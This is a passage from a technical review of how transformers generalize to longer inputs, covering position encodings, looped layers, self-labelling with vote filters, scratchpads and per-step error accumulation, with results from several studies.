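A network can also omit the position encoding, an option known as NoPE. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that such a network can still recover positions if each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. Suppose every text begins with a special start token, and the first layer weights all available tokens equally, so each gets a weight of 1/t at position t. If the start token carries the value 1 and every other token carries 0, the blended value is 1/t, which the rest of the layer can convert into t. A later layer can then use a query containing (1, −t) and, for an earlier token at position i, a key containing (i, 1). Their dot product is i − t, so the score falls with distance, much as in ALiBi.

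A network without a position encoding needs at least two layers to use positions, because the first layer produces them only after its attention has run. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) proved in *Position Coupling* that a one-layer network without an encoding must start its answer the same way whatever the order of the tokens before the equals sign. It would give 12 + 34 and 43 + 21 the same first digit, although the sums are 46 and 64. They calculated that such a network can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right.

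Training may not find these weights, and the signal becomes fainter as texts grow, since 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only about 0.0001.

NoPE did surprisingly well in practice. In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared it with sinusoidal absolute positions, rotary encoding, ALiBi and T5's bias. They trained networks with about 107 million weights from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting, parity and translating commands such as "jump twice and run left" into a list of actions. At the lengths used in training, nearly all the networks were perfect or nearly so. On longer inputs, NoPE had the best average rank, followed by T5's bias. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and rotary encoding did little better than absolute positions. Average ranks give little indication of how large the gaps were.

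The attention patterns in the NoPE networks most resembled those in the T5 networks, which suggests that the NoPE networks had learned to use the distances between tokens. Both attended to nearby and distant tokens, while the ALiBi networks strongly favoured recent ones.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three models with 1.3 billion weights on computer code, in texts of 1,024 tokens. Beyond that length, the rotary model's predictions became drastically worse, whereas those of NoPE and ALiBi stayed good until about 1,800 tokens. On even longer texts, ALiBi was steadier than NoPE. But the next token in a piece of code often depends mainly on the last few tokens, so a model that can't use anything further back can still do well on this test.

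### Familiar positions, unfamiliar distances

The 2023 comparison couldn't establish why rotary encoding did badly, because longer texts both contain positions that were missing from training and put related tokens further apart. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated these two effects by keeping every text at 256 tokens. The network had to remember the ten tokens before one marker and write them out when it reached a second. The markers were 15 to 25 places apart in training, but could be closer together or much further apart in testing.

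All three schemes tested were accurate on the gaps used in training. On other gaps, NoPE did best and rotary encoding did worst, even though the rotary model had trained on every position in the text. Positions missing from training therefore can't fully explain its failures.

This can be reconciled with the result of Singh and colleagues, whose rotary network carried its rule over to longer texts, because their network always had to look back by the same distance. A rotary encoding guarantees that what a network has learned about a distance holds everywhere in the text, but not that the network can handle distances it has never needed. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) similarly describes ordinary rotary encoding as behaving like a lookup a fixed number of places back, and cites evidence that it may impair length generalization.

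NoPE's advantage in these experiments did not hold in small networks, where it fell behind the other schemes and sometimes failed to learn the copying task even at the trained gaps. Nevermann and Gros report the best of five runs, ranked by accuracy over trained and untrained gaps together, although they found only minor differences between runs. They scored each token with the correct earlier tokens supplied, so a mistake could not cause errors later in the copy.

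As the range of gaps in training widened in five stages from 0–5 to 0–50, networks did better on unfamiliar gaps, but the improvement was less than proportional to the extra variety.

A broader comparison makes it hard to recommend any scheme for general use. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, tried nine encodings in three sizes of network, which made 27 combinations, with five runs of each. They trained on sizes from 8 to 32 and counted a task as solved if a single network scored above 90% at every size tested up to 256. (They adjusted most scores so that guessing counted as zero.)

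Different tasks needed different encodings. Sinusoidal positions worked for fetching the item at a given place in a list. Relative encodings worked for finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol and reporting what came after it, a task that five of the 27 combinations solved. Only NoPE succeeded on a task with nested brackets of unlimited depth, and only in one of five runs at one network size. No combination solved binary addition.

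Altabaa and colleagues conclude that current theory cannot explain which encoding will suit which task. Their results also suggest that the 2023 ranking, in which NoPE had the best average over ten tasks, is of little use to someone who needs a network to handle one particular task.

### Numbering the columns

Addition is difficult for all these general schemes because the digits that must be added together move farther apart as the numbers grow. Two groups addressed this in 2024 by giving those digits the same position. McLeish and colleagues' version, Abacus embeddings, restarts the count at the beginning of each number and assigns 0 to everything that isn't a digit.

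Take 358 + 67 = 425. Written with the units first, it becomes 853 + 76 = 524, a text of ten tokens.

| Column | Digits of 358, 67 and 425 | Their ordinary positions | Their Abacus positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8, 7, 5 | 1, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Tens | 5, 6, 2 | 2, 6, 9 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Hundreds | 3, none, 4 | 3, none, 10 | 3, none, 3 |

To write the first digit of the answer, the network needs the digits with Abacus position 1. Their sum is 8 + 7 = 15, which gives 5 with 1 to carry. At position 2, 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 gives 2 with 1 to carry. Position 3 has only a 3, and the carry makes it 4.

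With two 100-digit numbers, the three units digits are at ordinary positions 1, 102 and 203. The distance between the first two has grown from 4 to 101, so a relative encoding doesn't line them up either. Their Abacus positions are all still 1. A network that has learned to combine digits with equal Abacus positions can do the same in every column.

A network trained on 20-digit numbers would still have no trained vector for the fiftieth column. To address this, McLeish and colleagues adapted randomized positions, a method that Anian Ruoss and colleagues proposed in 2023. The original method numbers the tokens in each training text with increasing whole numbers drawn at random from a large range, so a text of five tokens might get the positions 3, 17, 40, 41 and 88. Short texts can then train the vectors for high positions. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length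 Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) draw from a continuous range instead, which lets them combine the method with sinusoidal, rotary and ALiBi encodings.

Abacus embeddings keep the positions consecutive but start them at a random point between 1 and 100 in training. A 20-digit number might get positions 64 to 83. In testing, the count always starts at 1. The largest starting point, which the designer chooses, therefore sets a rough limit on how long a number the network can handle. The embeddings for the highest positions remain weak because those positions seldom appear in training.

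Random starting points help little without the shared columns. Cho and colleagues trained networks that used ordinary absolute positions with a random start. This trained all the position vectors, but the networks still could not add numbers much longer than the ones in training.

Standard transformers with Abacus embeddings, trained on sums of up to 20 digits, got 92.9% right on longer sums of up to 100 digits. McLeish and colleagues raised the accuracy to 99.1% by changing the layers, and networks with these changes still got at least 95% right at 120 digits, six times the training length. The previous record for addition was two and a half times the training length, and it used randomized positions with an encoding called FIRE. In FIRE, a small network calculates the adjustment to each attention score from the distance between two tokens relative to the length of the text.

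Cho and colleagues' version, position coupling, uses the same idea with a different layout. They pad the shorter number with a zero and reverse only the answer, so the example becomes 358 + 067 = 5240. If the random starting point is 6, the digits of 358 and of 067 both get positions 6, 7 and 8, and the digits of the answer get 8, 7, 6 and 5, so all the units digits have position 8.

Cho and colleagues counted a length as solved if the median network got at least 95% of the sums exactly right. Single-layer networks trained on up to 10 digits could add 70-digit numbers. Training on 20 digits raised this to 135, and training on 30 raised it to 200, the longest length in the main tests. Zhou and colleagues' networks had reached only 45 after training on 30 digits. However, Cho and colleagues used results on 200-digit sums to choose which version of the network to keep from each training run.

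They also proved that a one-layer transformer with two heads can add numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits, where d is the number of entries in each token's vector and the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 57 that is more than a million digits. In the construction, one head finds the two digits in the current column. The other works out the carry from the previous column by looking at its two digits and at the answer digit already written there. If the two digits add up to 9, for example, an answer digit of 0 means that a carry came in and must go on to the next column, while an answer digit of 9 means that there was none. Cho and colleagues found very similar attention patterns in a trained network. This is better evidence that the network had learned the procedure than its score alone would be.

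Networks with one to five layers did about equally well, and those with six did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suspect that the larger networks had room to learn shortcuts.

### The same information in the text

Designers can also mark the columns in the text itself. Zhou and colleagues attached labels to the digits, usually called index hints, which turn the example into something like a3b5c8 + a0b6c7 = a4b2c5. The hints double the length of the text, which can quadruple the time and memory needed for training, and the network also has to write the correct letters in its answer. In tests by Cho and colleagues, networks trained with index hints on numbers of up to 30 digits worked on numbers of at most 50 digits and failed completely from 70.

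Padding numbers to the same width keeps matching digits the same distance apart, which suits a relative encoding. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024) did this in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* by adding blank symbols in front of each number. Their network produced all the digits of the answer at once, so they didn't need to reverse the numbers. With a relative encoding, a network trained on at most 5 digits could add numbers several times as long, though its accuracy declined gradually. With absolute positions, accuracy collapsed at 6 digits.

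The padding also introduced a shortcut. In training, blank symbols had always separated the two numbers. When the numbers filled the full width of 50 digits, no blanks remained, and accuracy dropped abruptly. Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute the drop to the network having learned to rely on the blanks.

They also tried to teach the network about columns by example. They kept absolute positions and added training sums with zeros attached to the right of both numbers, so that 12 + 34 might also appear as 12000 + 34000. The network became nearly perfect on these sums but did not learn to add longer numbers in general. In 10-digit sums, most of its mistakes were in the units column, even though it could add single digits. In the long sums it was trained on, the units digits had always been zero.

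The effect of the format also depends on the size of the network. In Cho and colleagues' experiments with position coupling, one-layer networks generalized almost perfectly when the format used both zero-padding and reversed answers. Six-layer networks did better than one-layer networks when either was missing, but slightly worse when both were present.

### What the designer has to know

The successful schemes for addition all give the network the same information, which is that digits of equal place value belong together. People use this fact when they add in columns. The network still has to learn how to add two digits and carry, but it no longer has to learn which digits to add.

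When a task can grow in more than one way, an encoding helps only with the kind of growth its designer planned for. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, Abacus embeddings scored 68.6% and FIRE scored 55.3%. When the lists grew to 30 numbers, Abacus embeddings scored only 9.7%, while FIRE scored 21.4%. Abacus embeddings encode each digit's place within its number, but not the number's place in the list. When the numbers and lists both grew, no encoding reached 5%.

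New tasks therefore need new designs. For multiplication, Sabbaghi and colleagues gave every digit of a number the same position and added a relative encoding. Cho and colleagues coupled rows and columns separately in a task based on the game Minesweeper, in which the network counts the mines around each square. After training on boards up to 9 squares wide, the network was right more than 98% of the time on boards 12 squares wide and nearly 90% of the time on boards 14 squares wide.

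In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) trained networks to add many numbers at once by writing out running totals. They gave each token two positions, one for its column and one for the number it belongs to. Networks trained on up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits got at least 90% right on 30 numbers of 30 digits. Networks that wrote the same running totals but used FIRE, another position encoding, or no encoding failed on 13 numbers of 13 digits. For multiplication, each token had three positions, and accuracy was at least 78.55% when multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15.

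Cho and colleagues acknowledge in *Position Coupling* that their method is for tasks whose structure is known. They leave it to future work to uncover hidden structure automatically.

A designer can know the structure of a task without knowing its answers. Someone who knew which cells of a large grid affect each other could number them suitably without having run the grid for long. For the century program, a designer could number the memory cells and record which instructions use them, which might help a network carry out one step on a larger memory. But a numbering that helped the network skip most of the steps would have to reflect how the state after a hundred years depends on the state at the start, and nobody knows that. For a judgement about whether a body of research supports a conclusion, it isn't clear which items should share a position.

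The designer then has to fall back on a general-purpose encoding. Scores at the lengths seen in training give little help in choosing one, because nearly all the schemes compared by Kazemnejad et al. and by Nevermann and Gros did well at those lengths.

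## Do repeated layers or added training data extend the range?

A standard transformer's fixed number of layers limits how much computation it can do on a long problem. One remedy is to apply a single block of layers repeatedly. The weights are the same on every pass, so engineers can train the network with ten passes and later run it with fifty. Another is to keep the design and add longer examples to the training data, either from a related task or labeled by the network itself.

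### More passes for longer problems

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) tested repeated blocks on bit strings, mazes and chess puzzles. Their networks resembled image classifiers and processed the whole input on every pass instead of reading one token at a time. In the bit-string task, the network had to predict at each position whether the number of 1s so far was odd.

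After training on 32-bit strings, networks that repeat one block of layers got 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings right with about ten passes through the block, compared with 22% to 25% for similar networks with different weights in every layer. With extra passes, the repeating networks got more than 90% of the longer strings right. On mazes, repeating networks trained on 9 × 9 grids with 20 passes solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes, and more than 70% with five extra passes.

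If these networks ran for too long, however, their answers got worse. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this overthinking and made two changes to prevent it. They supplied the original problem again on every pass, so that errors in the network's internal state could not erase it. In training, they also ran the network for a random number of passes, then trained it to finish solving the problem from the state it had reached. This discourages the network from learning rules that apply only on a particular pass, such as the fifth.

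With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings got 97% of 512-bit strings right after about 200 passes, while the earlier design got none right. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes and 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201. In 20 of the 26 failures, a single pixel was wrong.

There is also evidence besides the scores that these networks had learned a procedure. When Bansal and colleagues interrupted a network partway through a maze and replaced its internal state with the state from a different maze, it still solved the original one. It also recovered when they set its state to zero. A procedure that corrects itself this way can succeed despite errors in earlier passes, which may be why the network could run for thousands of passes.

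The changes helped less in chess, improving accuracy on harder puzzles by about 4%. Repeatedly filling in dead ends solves a maze of this kind at any size, but no comparably simple rule finds the best move in chess.

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, applied the idea to transformers. RASP-L, the language for describing what transformers learn easily, has no loops, so they considered tasks that can be solved by repeating a short RASP-L program about n times on an input of length n. For parity, each repetition shifts the string by one place and updates a running answer with the bit that arrives.

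Training used only the final answers and the number of passes through the block. The network was trained on its output after five passes for a five-bit string and after six for a six-bit string, so the same block had to work for any number of passes. Networks trained on strings of up to 20 bits were nearly perfect on strings of more than 40, whereas ordinary transformers do no better than chance on parity when strings are five bits longer than those in training. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) found similar reuse in a looped transformer trained on knowledge-graph inputs of up to length 12. An attention pattern inside it moved along the input step by step and continued past the twelfth position.

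The designer has to know roughly how the number of steps grows with the length of the problem. This is easy for the century program, but a loop that carries out one step per pass saves no computation over running the program.

### Where the loop fails

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how far repeating a layer extends the range. In the task, five people hold balls of different colours and swap them in pairs, and the network must predict who holds which ball at the end. The training examples had 2 to 10 swaps. The study compared a looped network, which applied a single layer once per swap, with a network of seven separate layers that used about the same amount of computation in training.

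| Number of swaps | Looped network, all five balls right | Seven separate layers, all five balls right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 (training range) | 100% | 100% |
| 11 to 19 | 90.6% | 28.1% |
| 20 to 40 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| 40 to 80 | Near zero | Near zero |

The loop roughly doubled the usable range, but the score then fell from 90.6% at around 15 swaps to 4.6% at 30. If every swap carried the same independent risk of error, the score at 30 would be about 82%. The much larger drop suggests that the computation itself breaks down on longer sequences, rather than that errors simply accumulate.

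A larger block extended the range further. With four layers and twice the width, the looped network reached 35.1% accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps, while a twelve-layer network without a loop still scored zero. In one network, running 25% more passes than swaps raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but running three passes per swap raised it only to 24.4%. Neither change fixed the network's failure on 40 to 80 swaps.

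These results also depended on writing each swap as a single token. When Jung and colleagues wrote each swap as several tokens, the one-layer looped network either failed to learn the task or, with absolute positions added, got 0.3% right at 11 to 19 swaps.

### Choosing when to stop

Looped transformers also need a rule for how many passes to run. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* compares several rules over 32 training runs each on binary addition and 18 on three other tasks. Runs that did equally well in the training range often differed greatly beyond it, as in Zhou and colleagues' addition experiments.

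One rule sets the number of passes through the repeated layers equal to the length of the input. Another varies that number at random by up to five during training, so the network has to answer correctly at a range of stopping points. A third adds a small component that learns which stopping points give good answers. All the networks trained on inputs shorter than 20, and the table gives their average accuracy at lengths from 20 to 60.

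| Task | Passes equal to length | Varied at random in training | Learned stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 14.3% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Nested brackets | 34.2% | 85.4% | 93.2% |
| Listing the distinct symbols | 64.5% | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| Copying | 43.8% | 54.4% | 41.3% |

Each network here stopped by its own rule. When the experimenters instead used the correct answers to pick the best stopping point for each question, the score for nested brackets under the simplest rule rose from 34.2% to 66.6%. Many of the networks could produce a right answer at some point, but a user without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop. Random variation in training nearly closed the gap between the two scores.

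The copying results show that runs can be consistent without being accurate. Learned stopping cut the standard deviation between runs to 2.7 percentage points, from 13.2 with the simplest rule, but it had the lowest accuracy of the three. Its runs were alike because they had settled on a similar, inadequate computation. Someone who could see only that the runs behaved alike might have taken this as a good sign.

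*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that repeats its layers several times for each incoming symbol and carries its internal state over to the next. The network had to name the bracket that would close the most recently opened one. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, it was right for about 80% of symbols in strings of 100,000, while looped transformers without the carried state did not generalize.

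The brackets were never nested more than five deep, so the longest string required no more memory than a short one. With one symbol in five wrong, almost no long string would pass an exact-match test.

### Borrowing length from a related task

Training data can extend the range without any change to the network. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers simultaneously on a main task with short inputs and a related task with longer ones. They then tested the transformers on the main task with the longer input lengths.

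| Main task | Longest in training | Related task | Longest in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 16 digits | Adding without carrying, and marking where carries occur | 32 digits |
| Addition | 16 digits | Subtraction | 32 digits |
| Addition | 8 digits | Multiplying by a three-digit number, with working | 16 digits |
| Copying a string | 16 characters | Finding the character that follows a given piece of the string | 32 characters |
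| Reversing a string and switching upper and lower case | 16 characters | Each of the two operations separately | 32 characters |
| Tracing a search through a maze | 32 points | Finding the shortest path | 64 points |

Networks trained only on addition failed soon after 16 digits. When training also included either related task at up to 32 digits, the best networks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, although they had not been trained on sums that long. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, where neither addition nor the related task had training examples.

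Training on longer text was not enough by itself. In a control experiment, the related task had the same format as addition but only required the network to copy the first number, and performance on long sums did not improve. When addition was trained with two helper tasks, removing either one weakened the effect, and removing the sums without carrying weakened it more.

This is probably because the tasks rely on some of the same mechanisms. As a network got better at long sums, the attention heads that mattered for addition became more like those that mattered for subtraction. Pretraining on ordinary text also helped. Cai and colleagues trained versions of SmolLM, a small language model, from successive stages of its pretraining on addition and maze-solving, and the later versions generalized better to longer inputs.

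However, transfer was unreliable. Networks that differed only in their starting weights got very different results, and accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits fluctuated throughout training. Transfer was strongest when the two tasks' training inputs differed in length by no more than about a factor of two.

This suggests that one way to approach an uncheckable question might be to find a similar one that can be checked. The similar question would need known answers at the full length or difficulty of the original, and it would have to require the same procedure. Some programs meet the first condition for the century program. For example, if a program only adds one to a counter every second, anybody can calculate its state after a hundred years. But a formula gives that answer, and a network could learn such formulas without getting any better at programs that have none.

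For disputed research, the related training tasks might be old disputes that later evidence has settled. A network could train on the evidence available at the time, with the eventual answer as the label. But the settled disputes may well be the easier ones, and two questions can look alike yet require different reasoning, as addition and copying the first number did.

Without answers to the main question, it would also be hard to tell whether transfer had happened. One can measure the similarity of attention patterns on two tasks without knowing any answers, but this similarity tracked success on long sums in the arithmetic experiments and did not track success in the string experiments. A different measure, based on which attention heads each task depends on, tracked success in both, but calculating it requires correct answers.

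### Labels from the network itself

Instead of borrowing longer examples from another task, a network can generate them. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, relied on the fact that networks are often right just outside their training range. For addition with the units first, they proceeded as follows:

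1. Train a transformer on 2 million correctly labelled sums of up to 16 digits.
2. Give it 50,000 sums of 17 digits and record its answers as labels, without checking them.
3. Train it further on the original sums and the new ones together.
4. Repeat with 18 digits, then 19, and so on.

The network became nearly perfect on 100-digit problems, although it was given correct labels only for problems of up to 16 digits. Harder tasks needed a filter between steps 2 and 3 to remove doubtful labels.

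| Task | Longest with correct labels | Length reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, units first | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | 120 characters | None |
| Addition, leading digit first | 10 digits | 75 digits | Length |
| Multiplication, with working | 5 × 5 digits | 10 × 10 digits | Length and vote |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Vote |

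Wrong answers tend to be too short, often because the network has skipped a step, which is why the length filter works. For multiplication, Lee and colleagues discarded any answer more than ten tokens shorter than the longest in its batch. For the vote, they trained five networks from different starting weights and kept a label only if at least four agreed on it. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the networks were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the labels kept by the vote were correct.

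Without filters, errors built up from round to round, because wrong labels at one length made the networks worse at the next. Accuracy on six-digit by six-digit products was 13.7% after seven rounds. The networks also learned their own mistakes, and over time they became less likely to correct a sum they had once labelled wrongly.

The kind of label error mattered as much as the number of errors. The network still performed well when the researchers replaced up to 80% of the labels in one round with random numbers of the right length. At the same error rate, the network's own wrong labels did more harm than random ones, because its mistakes follow a pattern that it can learn in the next round, while random errors cancel out.

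Lee and colleagues used correct answers only for the initial training and for measuring results, with one exception. In experiments that added several lengths per round to speed up training on addition and copying, they chose the lengths by measuring true accuracy. They acknowledge that true accuracy is usually unavailable in practice.

### What a vote removes

A small calculation shows why voting works so well against some errors. Suppose five networks are each right 31% of the time, independently of one another. The probability that at least four are right about the same question is

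5 × 0.31⁴ × 0.69 + 0.31⁵ ≈ 3.5%.

Now suppose that when a network is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of 1,000 wrong answers. The probability that at least four networks give the same wrong answer is then about one in a billion. The vote discards more than 96% of the questions, but almost all the remaining labels are correct.

Suppose the networks have also learned the same shortcut, which gives all five the same wrong answer on 1% of questions. Out of 10,000 questions, the vote keeps about 344 correct labels and 100 wrong ones, so only 77% of the kept labels are correct. More voters would make this worse. If eight out of ten networks had to agree, the vote would keep only about 20 correct labels and the same 100 wrong ones.

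Real networks fall somewhere between these cases. In the multiplication experiment, 6.7% of the surviving labels were wrong, and at least four networks had agreed on each wrong answer. Independent errors would hardly ever produce such agreement. Lee and colleagues also found that voting worked less well when all five networks trained on the same self-labelled data than when each had its own, which fits the idea that networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

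A filter that uses outside information doesn't have this weakness. In the maze task, a simple program can check that every move is legal and that the path ends in the right place. This check did no better than voting, which suggests that shared errors were rare, though nobody could have known that from the votes alone.

Self-training could in principle extend a predictor's range from programs that run for a day to programs that run for a century, in about 110 rounds if each round increased the running time by 10%. Addition suits this method because a 100-digit sum uses the same rules as a 16-digit sum. But if the century-long program contains a counter that acts only after fifty years, the networks could agree in every round and still all be wrong about the years after that. Language models that judge research have learned from much the same text and often from similar human ratings. Where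 those sources are mistaken, agreement between models is weak evidence, and so is one generation's approval of the next.

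## Does writing out intermediate steps extend the range?

A scratchpad adds computation through the text the network writes, rather than by repeating layers inside the network. Each token of working takes another pass through the layers, so the network can do more computation on a longer problem.

Nye and colleagues, who introduced scratchpads for transformers, also argued that writing out steps stops small numerical errors from building up, because each written step is a definite symbol. For example, an internal value slightly off from 6 becomes exactly 6 once the network writes it down as "6".

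The Turing machine, theorists' standard model of a computer, can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. It has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and what state the machine enters next. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if it writes roughly one token for each of the machine's steps. The number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Most earlier proofs relied on an idealized form of attention or on numerical precision that grew with the length of the text.

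Such proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Brösamle and Eckstein therefore also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out a systematic search. Transformers that wrote one continuous record failed once it grew too long. Transformers of the same size that periodically wrote a summary and continued from it alone reliably solved very hard Sudokus. A scratchpad reduces the work per token, but the longer text causes its own difficulties.

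### Early results

Nye and colleagues trained models with up to a billion weights on 100,000 additions of numbers with one to eight digits, then tested them on numbers with nine and ten digits. Models that answered directly failed completely on the longer additions. Among models that wrote out the carrying, larger ones did better. In polynomial evaluation, writing out the intermediate steps raised a trained model's accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%.

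The benefit came mainly from writing out the steps while answering. When the researchers trained a model with scratchpads and then retrained it to answer directly, the earlier training gave no significant advantage. Bai and colleagues later got a network to multiply without written steps, perhaps because they removed the steps gradually during training.

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested Google's LaMDA models on larger extrapolations than from eight digits to ten. One task was parity, with training on strings of up to about 20 bits and testing on strings of up to 40. In the other, the model had to read a short program that set variables to true or false and give the last variable's value. They compared fine-tuning, scratchpads, and prompting (putting a few solved examples in the model's input without changing its weights).

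| Method | Accuracy at training lengths | Accuracy at longer lengths | Better in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Near perfect | Poor | No |
| Prompting | Poor | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and prompting | Near perfect | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and scratchpad | Near perfect | Poor | No |
| Prompting and scratchpad | Fair | Fair | Yes |
| All three | Near perfect | Near perfect on parity only | Yes |

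For prompting without fine-tuning, "training lengths" means the lengths of the solved examples.

The scratchpad for parity gave the running answer after each bit, so the working for 11011011 was 10010010. Fine-tuned models wrote this correctly for short strings. For longer strings they made mistakes even in the first few steps, although they had mastered the same steps on short strings. Anil and colleagues added blank symbols so that every string had the same length and the relevant bit was always the same distance from the step that used it. This helped, but large errors remained. They concluded that the main problem was distraction, meaning that the models' attention failed to pick out the right bit when there were more to choose from.

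Prompting worked better when Anil and colleagues rewrote parity as a story about people who flip a coin or leave it alone. After a few short solved examples, the largest model could write out correct working for a story with 20 people. The researchers suspect that the model could already follow a coin through a series of flips, so the examples only had to show it the format. On the variable task, where the model was already weak, adding examples to fine-tuning made little difference at longer lengths.

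### Copying the last line with one change

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proposed a more general format in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*. A Turing machine changes very little of its tape at each step, so successive tapes are nearly identical. In a Turing Program, each line of the scratchpad likewise copies the previous line with a small edit.

For the sum 4324 + 139, the first lines of working are

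432e + 13j (1, 3)

43c + 1d (0, 63)

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column the network is working on. In the first line, e and j are 4 and 9, which add up to 13, so the brackets hold a carry of 1 and the result so far, 3. The second line drops the used digits and marks the next two, c and d, which are 2 and 3. With the carry they make 6, so the new carry is 0 and the result so far is 63. Two more lines complete the answer, 4463.

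This format reduces the distraction that Anil and colleagues found, because digits disappear from the line once the network has used them. It also turns most of the work into copying, which transformers can extend to longer texts with a suitable positional encoding. Hou and colleagues used a variant of ALiBi in which some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens and the others have no positional encoding.

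They trained a network with 150 million weights on numbers of 2 to 50 digits, and it got 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right. Accuracy on long sums still varied considerably across five sets of starting weights, though less than it did for Zhou and colleagues. The same method reached about 97% when multiplying a 100-digit number by a number of one or three digits, again after training on numbers of at most 50 digits.

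To test whether the method would work for any algorithm, Hou and colleagues generated ten Turing machines with random rules and trained a network on each. The networks predicted the next tape almost perfectly, even when the tape was two to three times as long as any in training. But this test covered only one step at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that errors might accumulate over a full run.

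### How errors accumulate

Suppose a computation has n steps and one wrong step spoils the result. The per-step accuracy p is the probability of carrying out a step correctly, given that all the earlier steps were correct. If p is the same at every step, the whole computation succeeds with probability

p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

To find the length at which the chance of success has fallen to one half, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms:

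n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Chance of getting 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.863 | 4.7 | Less than one in a million |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 99% |

When p is close to 1, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible computation about ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising p from 99% to 99.99% barely changes the score on such a test but makes the feasible computation about a hundred times as long.

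We can also use the formula to estimate how reliable Hou and colleagues' network was. Adding two 100-digit numbers in their format takes about 15,000 digits of working. If any wrong digit spoiled the answer, a 98% success rate would mean about one error in 750,000 digits. The century program takes 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, so a network would need an error rate of about one in 4 × 10¹⁸ to have an even chance of writing out the whole run correctly.

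*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the per-step accuracy of 0.863 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. In the task, ten people formed alliances and rivalries, and after each new alliance or rivalry the model had to update every relationship that followed from it. When the same model tracked seven changing variables, its per-step accuracy was 0.987, which gives a horizon of about 53 steps. Per-step accuracy therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

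### Where the formula goes wrong

Real steps are neither equally reliable nor independent. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but the best of those first tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

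The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns. Even when the record had no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they put more wrong totals into the record. Models with over 200 billion weights stayed accurate over long records without errors, but still made more mistakes when the record contained them. A language model learns to continue text the way it began, so a text full of errors makes further errors more likely.

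Chapra and colleagues conclude from this tendency that pⁿ is too optimistic. Their reasoning is not quite right, because what happens after the first mistake can't affect the chance of making no mistakes. It matters only for a run that might otherwise have recovered. pⁿ overestimates the chance of a flawless run mainly because p falls as the text grows, even when everything so far is correct, so a value of p measured on short problems will be too high for long ones.

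Uneven difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose a model always gets the first 99 steps of a 100-step computation right and the last step wrong. Its average accuracy per step is 0.99, so the formula predicts that it will succeed 37% of the time, but it never does.

Other effects make the formula underestimate how often final answers are right. A model can make a mistake and still reach the right answer, by correcting itself or by luck. In the task about alliances, 56% of Claude's correct answers followed working that contained an error. With ten updates, Claude was right in 5% of trials, while the fitted formula predicts 23%. With 50 updates, it was again right in 5%, while the formula predicts less than 0.1%. There were only 40 trials at each length, but a single value of p clearly doesn't fit both results.

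### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

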